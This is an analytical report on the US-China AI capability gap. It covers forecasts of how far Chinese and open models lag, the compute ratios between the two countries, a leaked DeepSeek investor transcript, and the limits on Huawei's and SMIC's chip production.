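The forecast also depends on the compute needed to catch up falling more slowly than the ratio grows. Egan reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months, and that following others takes far fewer resources than going first. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1 appeared. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, including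 through smuggled chips and distillation. A chip shortage mainly affects the homegrown part. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, warns that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip curbs for this reason.

Anthropic's forecast allows for this, because it predicts a lead of 12 to 24 months only if the United States curbs distillation as well as restricting chips. The company adds that distillation needs a minimum of compute, so a severe enough shortage would impair it too. Forecasts that rest on chips alone are more vulnerable. If the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and the rate of efficiency gains both stay constant, the follower stays the same number of months behind. The lag grows if the ratio grows, but if the compute needed for copying also starts to fall faster, the ratio can rise for years without increasing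 the lag.

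## The forecasts that the gap will stay small, or that chips will limit something else

Few people dispute that American companies have far more AI chips than Chinese companies do. Some forecasters still expect Chinese models, and open models with them, to stay a few months behind the American frontier or to catch up. Others think the shortage will hurt China mainly by limiting how many models it can build and how widely it can use them.

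### Why more chips might not mean a longer lead

American developers have already used far more compute in a single training run than Chinese developers without gaining a long lead. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, compared the largest training runs of 2025 for which figures are public. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Luong nevertheless found American closed models only "slightly ahead" of Chinese open ones by most measures.

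One of Luong's explanations is diminishing returns, since each generation of models needs much more compute than the last to improve modestly. That explains a small gap better than a shrinking one. If every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points to a model's score, a 33-fold compute advantage would give a lead of about one and a half times that number, and the lead would stay constant as long as the ratio did. If the ratio grew, the gap would widen.

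Open publication helps too, because Chinese laboratories can build on each other's models instead of pre-training their own. DeepSeek adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models and said the result could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Luong concludes that this openness lets China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints". But somebody still has to train the base models, and sharing them does not reduce the compute that training requires.

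Luong warns that the United States could lose users around the world and its influence over technical standards even if it keeps a narrow technical lead. Luong does not predict that Chinese models will overtake American ones.

Scarcity may also make Chinese developers better at using the chips they have. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told Congress that they put so much work into efficiency "largely out of necessity", though he also gave smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation as likely reasons why they had stayed close. Chan thinks the export controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run. Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. But their share rose partly because Nvidia was excluded, so the increase does not necessarily mean that China has more compute.

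Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. In November 2025 he said that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI", according to The National (2025). On December 1, 2026, he told Congress in written remarks that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own chip industry. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that Nvidia has a financial reason to want access to China, whose AI market Huang has put at $50 billion. His forecast suits Nvidia because, if China is close behind and will make its own chips anyway, a ban would reduce Nvidia's sales and gain the United States little.

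Huang explained his reasons in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said China has enough spare electricity to make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many. He called the AI chips that China makes with an older, 7-nanometre process "plenty good" because they resemble Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which he said companies had trained most current models. He added that limited compute leads Chinese researchers to invent "extremely smart algorithms", and that most advances in AI have come from algorithms rather than hardware. He also said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, and that China already had that much.

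Patel objected that by some estimates China can produce only a tenth as much processing power as the United States. He also said that China's older memory chips are much slower, and that Nvidia will keep moving to better manufacturing processes while China stays at 7 nanometres. Huang replied that Huawei had shipped millions of chips and could link more of them together.

The number of chips is the weak point in Huang's argument. Cheap electricity makes up for inefficient chips only if a country can manufacture enough of them, and Huang gave no figure for the total compute that Huawei's chips provide. He also said the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. By that figure, China would have "plenty" only if leading models needed very little compute.

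Part of the argument has held up, since Anthropic's researchers consider Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview. But that does not show that Z.ai could have reached that level first, or that it can match the models American companies are now training on newer chips.

Confidence that the gap was closing was high in July 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models within days of each other. Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". But Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, was about three months behind at release, according to Raschka's measurements.

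### The line that reached zero on December 3

Dborin's forecast in June was partly a joke, but it is a useful test of the idea that the gap is closing because it named a date. The lag on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and Dborin extended a straight line of best fit until the lag reached zero.

Dborin's results for individual benchmarks show why the average lag had stayed flat. Open models had gone from 15 months behind in coding to only one or two, while the lag had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. Much of the progress therefore came from coding, where open developers could not repeat a gain that large because so little of the lag remained.

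On that date, open models were still about three months behind. Even at its release a month earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as far behind as DeepSeek V4 Pro had been at its release. Allowing for differences in how the two lags were calculated, the shortest lag at release had stopped falling.

The forecast looks better on old tests than on new ones. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or answers. The best open model was three points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one. The 12-point figure includes Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models that anyone could download that day were 26 points behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all other models on one of the nine tests, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's command line. It trailed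 furthest on a broad exam of expert knowledge and reasoning and on scientific research tasks.

*How far behind are open models?* also found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the private ones and four to six months behind on the public ones. The gap in that data was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A forecaster who looked only at public scores could easily have mistaken progress on familiar tests for a general trend.

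Extending a straight line also leaves out how followers catch up. A developer that learns from a stronger model's outputs has to wait until that model exists and then needs time for training, so copying can shorten the lag but not eliminate it. To close the gap entirely, open developers would have to reach new capabilities on their own as early as the leaders do. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says open models are in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

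### Enough chips for a few models

In April 2025 Lennart Heim predicted that China's models would probably match American ones that year, and that this would matter less than people feared. His RAND essay, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and has less room to try new designs. Heim put the American share of AI compute at 77% and China's at 12%. He thought China could train some competitive models with its share, but would have fewer leading laboratories and could serve fewer users.

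As a made-up example, suppose training a leading model tied up 2% of all AI compute. With Heim's shares, the United States could train 38 such models at once and China six, so each country would have at least one excellent model. If training one tied up 15%, the United States could train five and China none.

This is why Heim thought the controls "may eventually bite harder". Developers used two chips for a leading model in 2012 and were building clusters of hundreds of thousands by 2025. He estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that the Huawei chips would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate.

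Heim expected the American advantage to matter most in the use of AI. If AI systems can do the work of remote employees, the number a country can run depends on its compute. He thought the United States could run roughly ten times as many as China, although his own percentages work out to only about six times as many. Patel made a similar point about security, telling Huang that a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

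The prediction for 2025 partly came true. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about a month old, on the Artificial Analysis index and cost a quarter as much to use. China had not caught up on harder tests. UK AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind in cyber skills.

Heim's other prediction had no date, so it cannot be proved wrong. The controls have not yet had a clear effect on the quality of the best models, since Epoch AI still found an average lag of only four months in the first part of 2026. The signs of an effect on quantity are stronger. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned in late November of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Heim expected this kind of damage,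 but the article also reports that the new US rules will probably slow model development.

Users outside China who run open models on their own chips would barely notice such a shortage at first. It could still lengthen the lag if it reduced the number of Chinese laboratories trying to beat the best open model.

Luong argues that a shortage of advanced chips need not stop China from using AI widely. A factory in Guangdong needs only a small vision model running on local hardware to inspect its products, and the data it collects can improve the next version of the model. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in automated work, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest models. If they are right, the export controls do little to restrict AI in manufacturing, where Luong thinks China has its greatest advantage. Heim's argument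 applies better to work that needs large models, such as AI research. How much a shortage harms China therefore depends partly on how much valuable work small models can do.

### Money before chips

Lambert expects American closed developers to pull clearly ahead, but he thinks their Chinese rivals will have funding problems first. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he wrote that he was surprised the difference in compute had not already produced a growing gap. He predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have trouble with funding "as soon as later this year" and that the effects would show in their models three to nine months later. If the trouble began in the second half of 2026, the effects would appear between October 2026 and September 2027.

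Lambert reasons that investors will eventually want revenue, and it is still unclear which businesses can support giving models away. American companies can also afford to spend far more than Chinese ones. Luong cites estimates that four of them put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Chan puts the American companies' planned spending for 2026 at $650 billion.

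The evidence on funding is mixed so far. Investors were eager in January 2026, when the Chinese developer MiniMax raised $619 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong and the price doubled on the first day. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that by December capital markets were holding back from anything related to China, and it cites reports that banks had paused loans for projects linked to data centres with Chinese tenants. But those lenders seem to have been reacting to the American crackdown on chips. If so, the chip shortage is causing the shortage of money, the reverse of the order Lambert predicted.

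The effects of the chip shortage and a lack of money will be hard to separate, because the US rule on overseas computing should begin to affect models during 2027, which overlaps with Lambert's period. Comparing companies might help, since Alibaba and Tencent have large businesses to pay for their AI work while start-ups depend more on investors. If only the start-ups fell behind, lack of money would be the more likely cause, but the chip shortage would be a better explanation if the large companies slowed down as well.

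### The factual questions behind the forecasts

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions:

- How many chips will Chinese developers have? Huang thinks China already makes plenty. Chan cites plans for about 750,000 of Huawei's latest chips and 500,000 Cambricon chips in 2026, but he warns that Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in large volumes. Anthropic expects Huawei's output to shrink relative to Nvidia's.

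- How much restricted compute do they obtain anyway? In 2025 Heim wrote that even the highest estimates of smuggling typically involved tens of thousands of chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which would mean hundreds of thousands of chips. If so much has leaked, the small gap of recent years says little about what well-enforced controls would do.

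- Can efficiency make up for missing chips? Huang and Chan think scarcity pushes Chinese researchers to find better methods. American companies can adopt those methods once they are public and apply them to many more chips, so the benefit to China may be brief.

- Do reinforcement learning and inference make a compute advantage more valuable? Lambert thinks closed developers could gain a clear technical lead by training on feedback from people who use their agents at work. This would connect the two halves of Heim's argument, because a company that served fewer users would also end up with weaker models.

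- How much do Chinese models owe to distillation? Lambert does not expect limits on it to decide the balance between open and closed models, and Chan says it can improve a model only so far. Anthropic considers such limits essential to its forecast of a long American lead.

- Will Chinese companies keep publishing their best weights? Luong describes sustained government support for open models, while Anthropic believes that companies are already moving away from them.

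## What DeepSeek's founder and other Chinese developers say about chips

Most of the people who run Chinese AI laboratories say they trail American ones because of a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said so most strongly in a talk to investors, the text of which leaked in July 2026. Neither he nor the company had confirmed the text when the press reported on it.

### Liang's 2024 interview

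In July 2024 Liang told a Chinese interviewer that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips. He had no investors to impress at the time, because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid all of DeepSeek's costs.

He blamed chips for only part of the gap. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were worse, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. By that estimate, they would have needed four times as much compute for the same result even without an embargo. He said the real gap was between originality and imitation, and he also thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise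 talented people.

### What DeepSeek's technical reports blame on compute

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek wrote that its new model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to fix this with more pre-training. V3.2 also had to write longer answers to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, and it did worse on complex tasks. DeepSeek did not attribute either problem to a lack of chips.

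*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists V4's limitations as a complicated design and training instabilities that the company's researchers did not fully understand. It does not list compute among them. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

DeepSeek published enough detail for a rough estimate of V4 Pro's training compute. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, its active parameters, to process each token (a fragment of text). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb that multiplies active parameters by tokens and then by six. The rule gives about 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of Luong's figure for xAI's Grok 4. It leaves out reinforcement learning, so the true ratio could be quite different.

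DeepSeek also released a smaller model, V4 Flash, which it trained on nearly the same amount of text. By the same rule, V4 Pro took about four times as much compute as V4 Flash. The scores below are percentages, and both models used their highest reasoning effort.

| Test | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Best closed model in DeepSeek's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 34.1 | 57.9 | 75.6 |
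| Tasks on a computer's command line (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 56.9 | 67.9 | 75.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 91.6 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT, February 2026) | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.7 |

V4 Pro did much better on factual questions and clearly better on command-line tasks, but hardly any better on mathematics or short programming problems, where both models were already close to the maximum score. This fits what DeepSeek wrote about V3.2, although V4 Pro's advantage on facts may come as much from having more parameters to store them in as from the extra compute. But a lack of compute does not explain every difference between companies. On the factual questions, V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which scored about 46% and 45%, and lost only to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

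DeepSeek put much of its effort into making V4 efficient to run. When processing a million tokens of text, V4 uses 27% as much computation as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory to store the text. DeepSeek presents this as a way to handle long documents and tasks, but it also lets a company with few chips serve more customers.

### The leaked minutes

In May 2026 Liang spoke online for about four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript leaked on July 23, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). The round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

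Liang traced every difference between American and Chinese AI, including differences in talent, to compute. He considered Chinese researchers as able as American ones, but said they could run fewer experiments and so got less practice. He said Chinese companies lacked compute both because they could not buy enough chips and because they had less capital.

DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series (Hopper) chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang expected many more over the following months, nearly all from Nvidia. He wanted to spend the new money on chips within six months but doubted he could find enough at a reasonable price. He said DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done extremely well if the company managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026.

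Liang said the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as Chinese models, which had tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent the whole 50 billion yuan, and could not afford to run one either. Training one would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, with none left over for research. Huawei had offered DeepSeek about 16,000, or 8% of the 200,000 needed. Liang said DeepSeek had chosen the size of its models by working out what its chips could train, and that he saw no sign that making models larger would stop improving them.

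Liang counted four Huawei chips as equal to one of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for inference but estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much work as a Huawei chip in training. If that is right, the model Liang described would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips, and he understated the shortage. He gave no source for the figure of 800 billion parameters. His description of Chinese models soon went out of date, because Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 104 billion active parameters.

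Liang's other answers also contradict the claim that compute explains everything. He told an investor that the main gap in post-training was in high-quality labelled data. He said Chinese companies had worked on this seriously for only about six months and needed time rather than more money or chips, according to a translation in The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. In an earlier answer, he said labelling was too expensive. He also said that research on continual learning, which he regards as the next big problem in AI, takes ideas and very few chips.

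He was less worried about serving customers. DeepSeek had set a high price for one of its models because it feared too much demand, then cut the price by three quarters. He expected demand, rather than compute, to limit sales to businesses. Heim predicted nearly the opposite, that China would train a few excellent models and then struggle to run them widely. At least in May, the chip shortage mainly limited how large a model DeepSeek could train.

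### How far behind Liang thought DeepSeek was

Accounts of the minutes differ on the lag. Zhang gives 12 to 18 months, with a target of three to six. Other summaries give six to 12 months, or up to two years. They differ because Liang, according to the transcript, used all of these figures in a single answer. He started with 12 months, changed it to 12 to 18, offered six to 12 as an alternative, and then said that, put simply, DeepSeek was two years behind while using a twentieth of the American compute. In the next sentence he changed the two years to one to two. He was plainly guessing, so no single figure from that answer deserves much weight.

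Liang hoped to cut the lag to six or three months while using "one part in several" of the American compute, a condition that Zhang's article leaves out. The Chinese phrase normally means more than a tenth, so his target depended on DeepSeek at least doubling its share.

A target of three to six months is also odd because DeepSeek had already claimed that lag for V4 Pro in reasoning. Liang was probably comparing DeepSeek with stronger models that the public could not use. He said elsewhere in the talk that a competitor's large unreleased model was still well ahead. Matching it might take about 150 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek could start training a model that size no earlier than the end of 2026. For models the public can use, most independent estimates of the lag are well below 12 months. Liang also said that Chinese developers might match foreign models within a year or two,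 or even during 2026, as long as the current approach to AI did not change.

### Whether the transcript is genuine

In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the text and that DeepSeek had not immediately responded to questions. Their anonymous sources said DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. This suggests that the leak came from a real meeting, but it does not confirm any particular number. Other details also fit. For example, Liang dates DeepSeek's latest release to the end of April, when the V4 preview came out, but a forger could have known that too.

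Even if the recording is genuine, the transcript may be unreliable. It is full of errors typical of speech-recognition software, and one sentence gives the size of a future DeepSeek model as 150, 156 or 255 billion active parameters. An investor also asks about catching up with "Office" and "MIS" in coding, and Liang calls the first a fairly certain goal and the second an uncertain one. The Low Down takes "MIS" to be DeepSeek's own training software, but DeepSeek would not be trying to catch up with its own software. The names are more likely Anthropic's Opus and Mythos. If so, Liang expected to match Opus, which Anthropic sells to everyone, but was unsure about matching Mythos, which Anthropic was limiting to selected organisations.

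### Other Chinese developers

Liang's view was already common among his competitors. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes a discussion among several of them at a conference held by Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts of it into research on the next generation of models, while Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took up most of their compute.

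Lin's account, unlike Liang's, supports Heim's point that a shortage of chips for serving customers can also slow work on the next model. At Alibaba, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. DeepSeek may have avoided this problem partly because it never tried hard to win users.

Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies had many unreleased models. This was an informed suspicion, since Tang had no access to those models. Speakers at the conference were generally cautious and put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

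Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, partly disagreed. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He said China needed better chipmaking, but its researchers were already expert at getting results from few chips and lacked the willingness to take risks on a new approach. Liang had said something similar in 2024. More chips would not directly fix this unwillingness to take risks.

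The delivery company Meituan announced in June that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham considers the claim technically feasible and estimates that the training took about 10^25 operations, roughly as many as V4 Pro's. But Meituan did not say how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips, and independent tests place LongCat well below the leading models. LongCat shows that Chinese chips can train a large model. Liang did not deny this, but complained that Huawei could not make enough chips.

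### What the speakers stood to gain

Blaming chips is convenient for a founder because it spares his staff from criticism and gives him a way to explain to investors what their money is for. Liang also had a reason to make the shortage sound severe, since the investors in DeepSeek's round included a state fund and Beijing was restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 at the time. The claim of using a twentieth of the American compute also makes being behind look like an achievement.

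However, a Chinese executive who wanted Washington to relax the controls would do better to argue, as Huang does, that they do not work. Liang was also speaking in private, and the host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details such as the number of chips. Several of his remarks could only hurt DeepSeek. He told investors who were committing billions that their money could not buy a model of the largest size, and he described a longer lag than the company had published. He also said that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than larger companies did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. If the transcript is genuine, these admissions are better evidence than the sweeping claim that compute explains every difference.

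These statements are evidence that a shortage of chips holds DeepSeek back, but Liang expected the gap to shrink as DeepSeek bought more chips. He thought Huawei's production would be too small through 2028 but probably large enough in five years. Until Huawei can make more, most of DeepSeek's new compute has to come from Nvidia. Since Nvidia halted its licensed shipments in November, Liang's plan has depended on chips that DeepSeek already has or can get in some other way.

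## How many chips Chinese developers have and can expect

Pilz and Khan (2026) project that at the end of 2026, the five leading American AI developers will have, on average, about ten times as much compute as the five leading Chinese ones. This is their central estimate, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18 times. They project an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents for the American companies and 130,000 for the Chinese ones, where one B300-equivalent is the processing throughput of one Nvidia B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. They wrote the December report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that warned against large H200 sales.

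Individual companies can be far from the average. A Hopper chip such as the H100 or H200 does about two-fifths as much arithmetic as a B300, so the 20,000 or so Hopper chips that Liang described in May equal roughly 8,000 B300s. That is about 6% of the Chinese average, although DeepSeek was expecting many more chips. The companies that publish the strongest open weights may not have the most compute, so the ratio that matters for open models could be well above ten.

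Pilz and Khan also find that the United States has 11 times as much compute as China if they count chips by location, but only 8.1 times as much if they count by the user's nationality, mainly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. If the American total were the same in both counts, about a quarter of the compute Chinese companies use would be outside China. The two American totals are not exactly the same, because American companies also use chips in other countries.

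### How analysts count other people's chips

No public register shows who owns AI chips. Analysts usually start with supply, using a manufacturer's revenue and prices, or the output of its factories, to estimate how many chips of each type it sold. They multiply those numbers by the speed of each chip to get total computing power, then divide it among buyers using company accounts, reported orders and evidence about data centres.

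They then have to work out who uses the chips, because the user is often not the owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. All except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of their compute. A count by owner would therefore greatly understate how much compute developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use.

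The Chinese half of the ratio is less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because several of the largest data-centre landlords are unlisted and so publish few accounts. Few developers say what hardware they trained on, also according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, which checked the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform.

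Smuggling adds much more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, China's total could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. Compared with the total based on the median, the high total would cut the ratio by about a third and the low total would raise it by roughly a quarter.

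Converting all chips into one unit can also mislead. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes close to the H100 in its specifications, but DeepSeek's researchers found it only 60% as good in use. Converting Chinese chips by their specifications therefore overstates China's supply.

Other recent estimates of the national ratio are mostly a little lower than Pilz and Khan's. They come from Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought; the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*; and *Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of scenarios that the research firm Rhodium Group published on December 2.

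| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | Average of the top five developers in each country | about 10 |
| Pilz and Khan | Countries, by location of chips | 11 |
| Pilz and Khan | Countries, by user of chips | 8.1 |
| Parrack | Countries | about 9 |
| Parrack | One leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart | about 3.5 |
| Freedom Frequency | Countries | about 7 |
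| Rhodium Group | Compute in the US and compute available to Chinese firms, before tighter enforcement | 6 |

The national figures agree fairly well, considering how little anybody can observe directly. The company figures disagree, with Parrack's ratio of 3.5 far outside Pilz and Khan's interval. A comparison with the best-supplied Chinese company would give a lower ratio than a comparison with the average of five companies, but this probably doesn't explain a threefold difference.

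### From design to finished chip

Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies can design AI chips, but getting them made is harder. Nvidia's chips are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that US rules forbid from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule further restricted Chinese designers' access to foreign factories, according to Rhodium Group.

Huawei got around the earlier rules in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and each Ascend 910C contains two. In its 2025 report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up this stock within nine months. If it did, Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for its 2026 Ascend chips.

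SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits in a single step. It uses older deep-ultraviolet machines to print each fine layer in several passes. Each pass takes time and has to line up with the others. TrendForce (2025) cites a report that this method probably lowers both yield and efficiency on SMIC's newest process. The Council on Foreign Relations considers SMIC stuck at the 7-nanometre generation. Nvidia's last chip of that generation was the A100, from 2020.

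Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. In a simple model, yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If a die covers 6 square centimetres and there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 55% of dies work. With twice as many defects, only 30% do. AI chips are large, so a poor process ruins a larger share of them than of small phone chips.

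SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, versus around three months for similar processes at TSMC. A production line that opens after April 2028 would therefore add no chips to China's supply that year. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that Huawei's AI chips also compete for SMIC's wafers with Cambricon's chips and Huawei's own smartphones.

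To become an AI chip, a working die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI considers HBM the tightest limit on Huawei's production in the near term. SemiAnalysis, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of HBM.

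Chinese companies stocked up on HBM before the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Samsung alone had shipped 11.4 million stacks, according to Wccftech. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.4 million chips if Huawei got all of it. Huawei has since announced its own HBM, developed with the Chinese memory maker CXMT, but nobody outside the two companies knows how fast CXMT can mass-produce it. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Including stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower substitutes raises the estimate for 2026 to just under 4%. Most of Huawei's present output may therefore depend on memory that will run out or that customs officers could seize.

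Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, and its planned Atlas 950 SuperPod would link 8,192 Ascend 950s, while Nvidia's comparable racks hold 72 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPods by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. Counting systems somewhat understates Huawei's relative capacity, since one SuperPod has more than a hundred times as many chips as an Nvidia rack. But RAND judged in 2025 that no Chinese company could match Nvidia's software and networking for coordinating such large systems.

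Chinese companies are nevertheless learning to train on such systems. The online retailer JD.com said in September that it had built a cluster of 10,000 domestic chips with the chip designer Moore Threads and other partners, according to the Chinese business outlet TMTPost. In December, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reported that ByteDance had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. Companies like these are increasingly limited by how many domestic chips they can buy, and less by whether the chips work for training.

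### Huawei's output in 2026 and 2027

The Council on Foreign Relations published its forecast in December 2025 to argue against the H200 sales. Its median case for Huawei is at the high end of public estimates, and its deliberately generous case assumes twice as many chips.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
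| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, generous case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share falls to 1% in 2027. Huawei's chip numbers grow faster than Nvidia's in both cases, but each Nvidia chip becomes much more powerful. The generous case has the same percentages for 2026 and 2027 as Anthropic's forecast of a growing American lead, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

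In September 2025 Huawei announced four chips: the Ascend 950PR and 950DT for 2026, the 960 for 2027 and the 970 for 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*). The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the 950s have less processing power than their predecessor, the 910C. It suspects that SMIC cannot make a chip as good as the 910C in volume, and that TSMC made most or all of the earlier chips. The 960, due at the end of 2027, would be the first of these chips to outperform Nvidia's H200, which was released in 2024.

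Estimates of how many chips Huawei is making vary widely. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites Bloomberg's sources, who said in 2025 that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* adds that the 1.6 million included dies already in Huawei's inventory. CNAS was much more pessimistic. According to a TIME article reposted on SemiWiki, it found that 890,000 H200s would be more than double the number of chips all Chinese manufacturers were likely to make in 2026, which implies fewer than 445,000.

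This disagreement matters less for the compute ratio than it seems to, because even two million Huawei chips in 2026 would amount to only about 4% of Nvidia's compute. The comparison leaves out other Chinese and American suppliers. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, while Google's custom chips already provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, about twice as much as all the compute in China.

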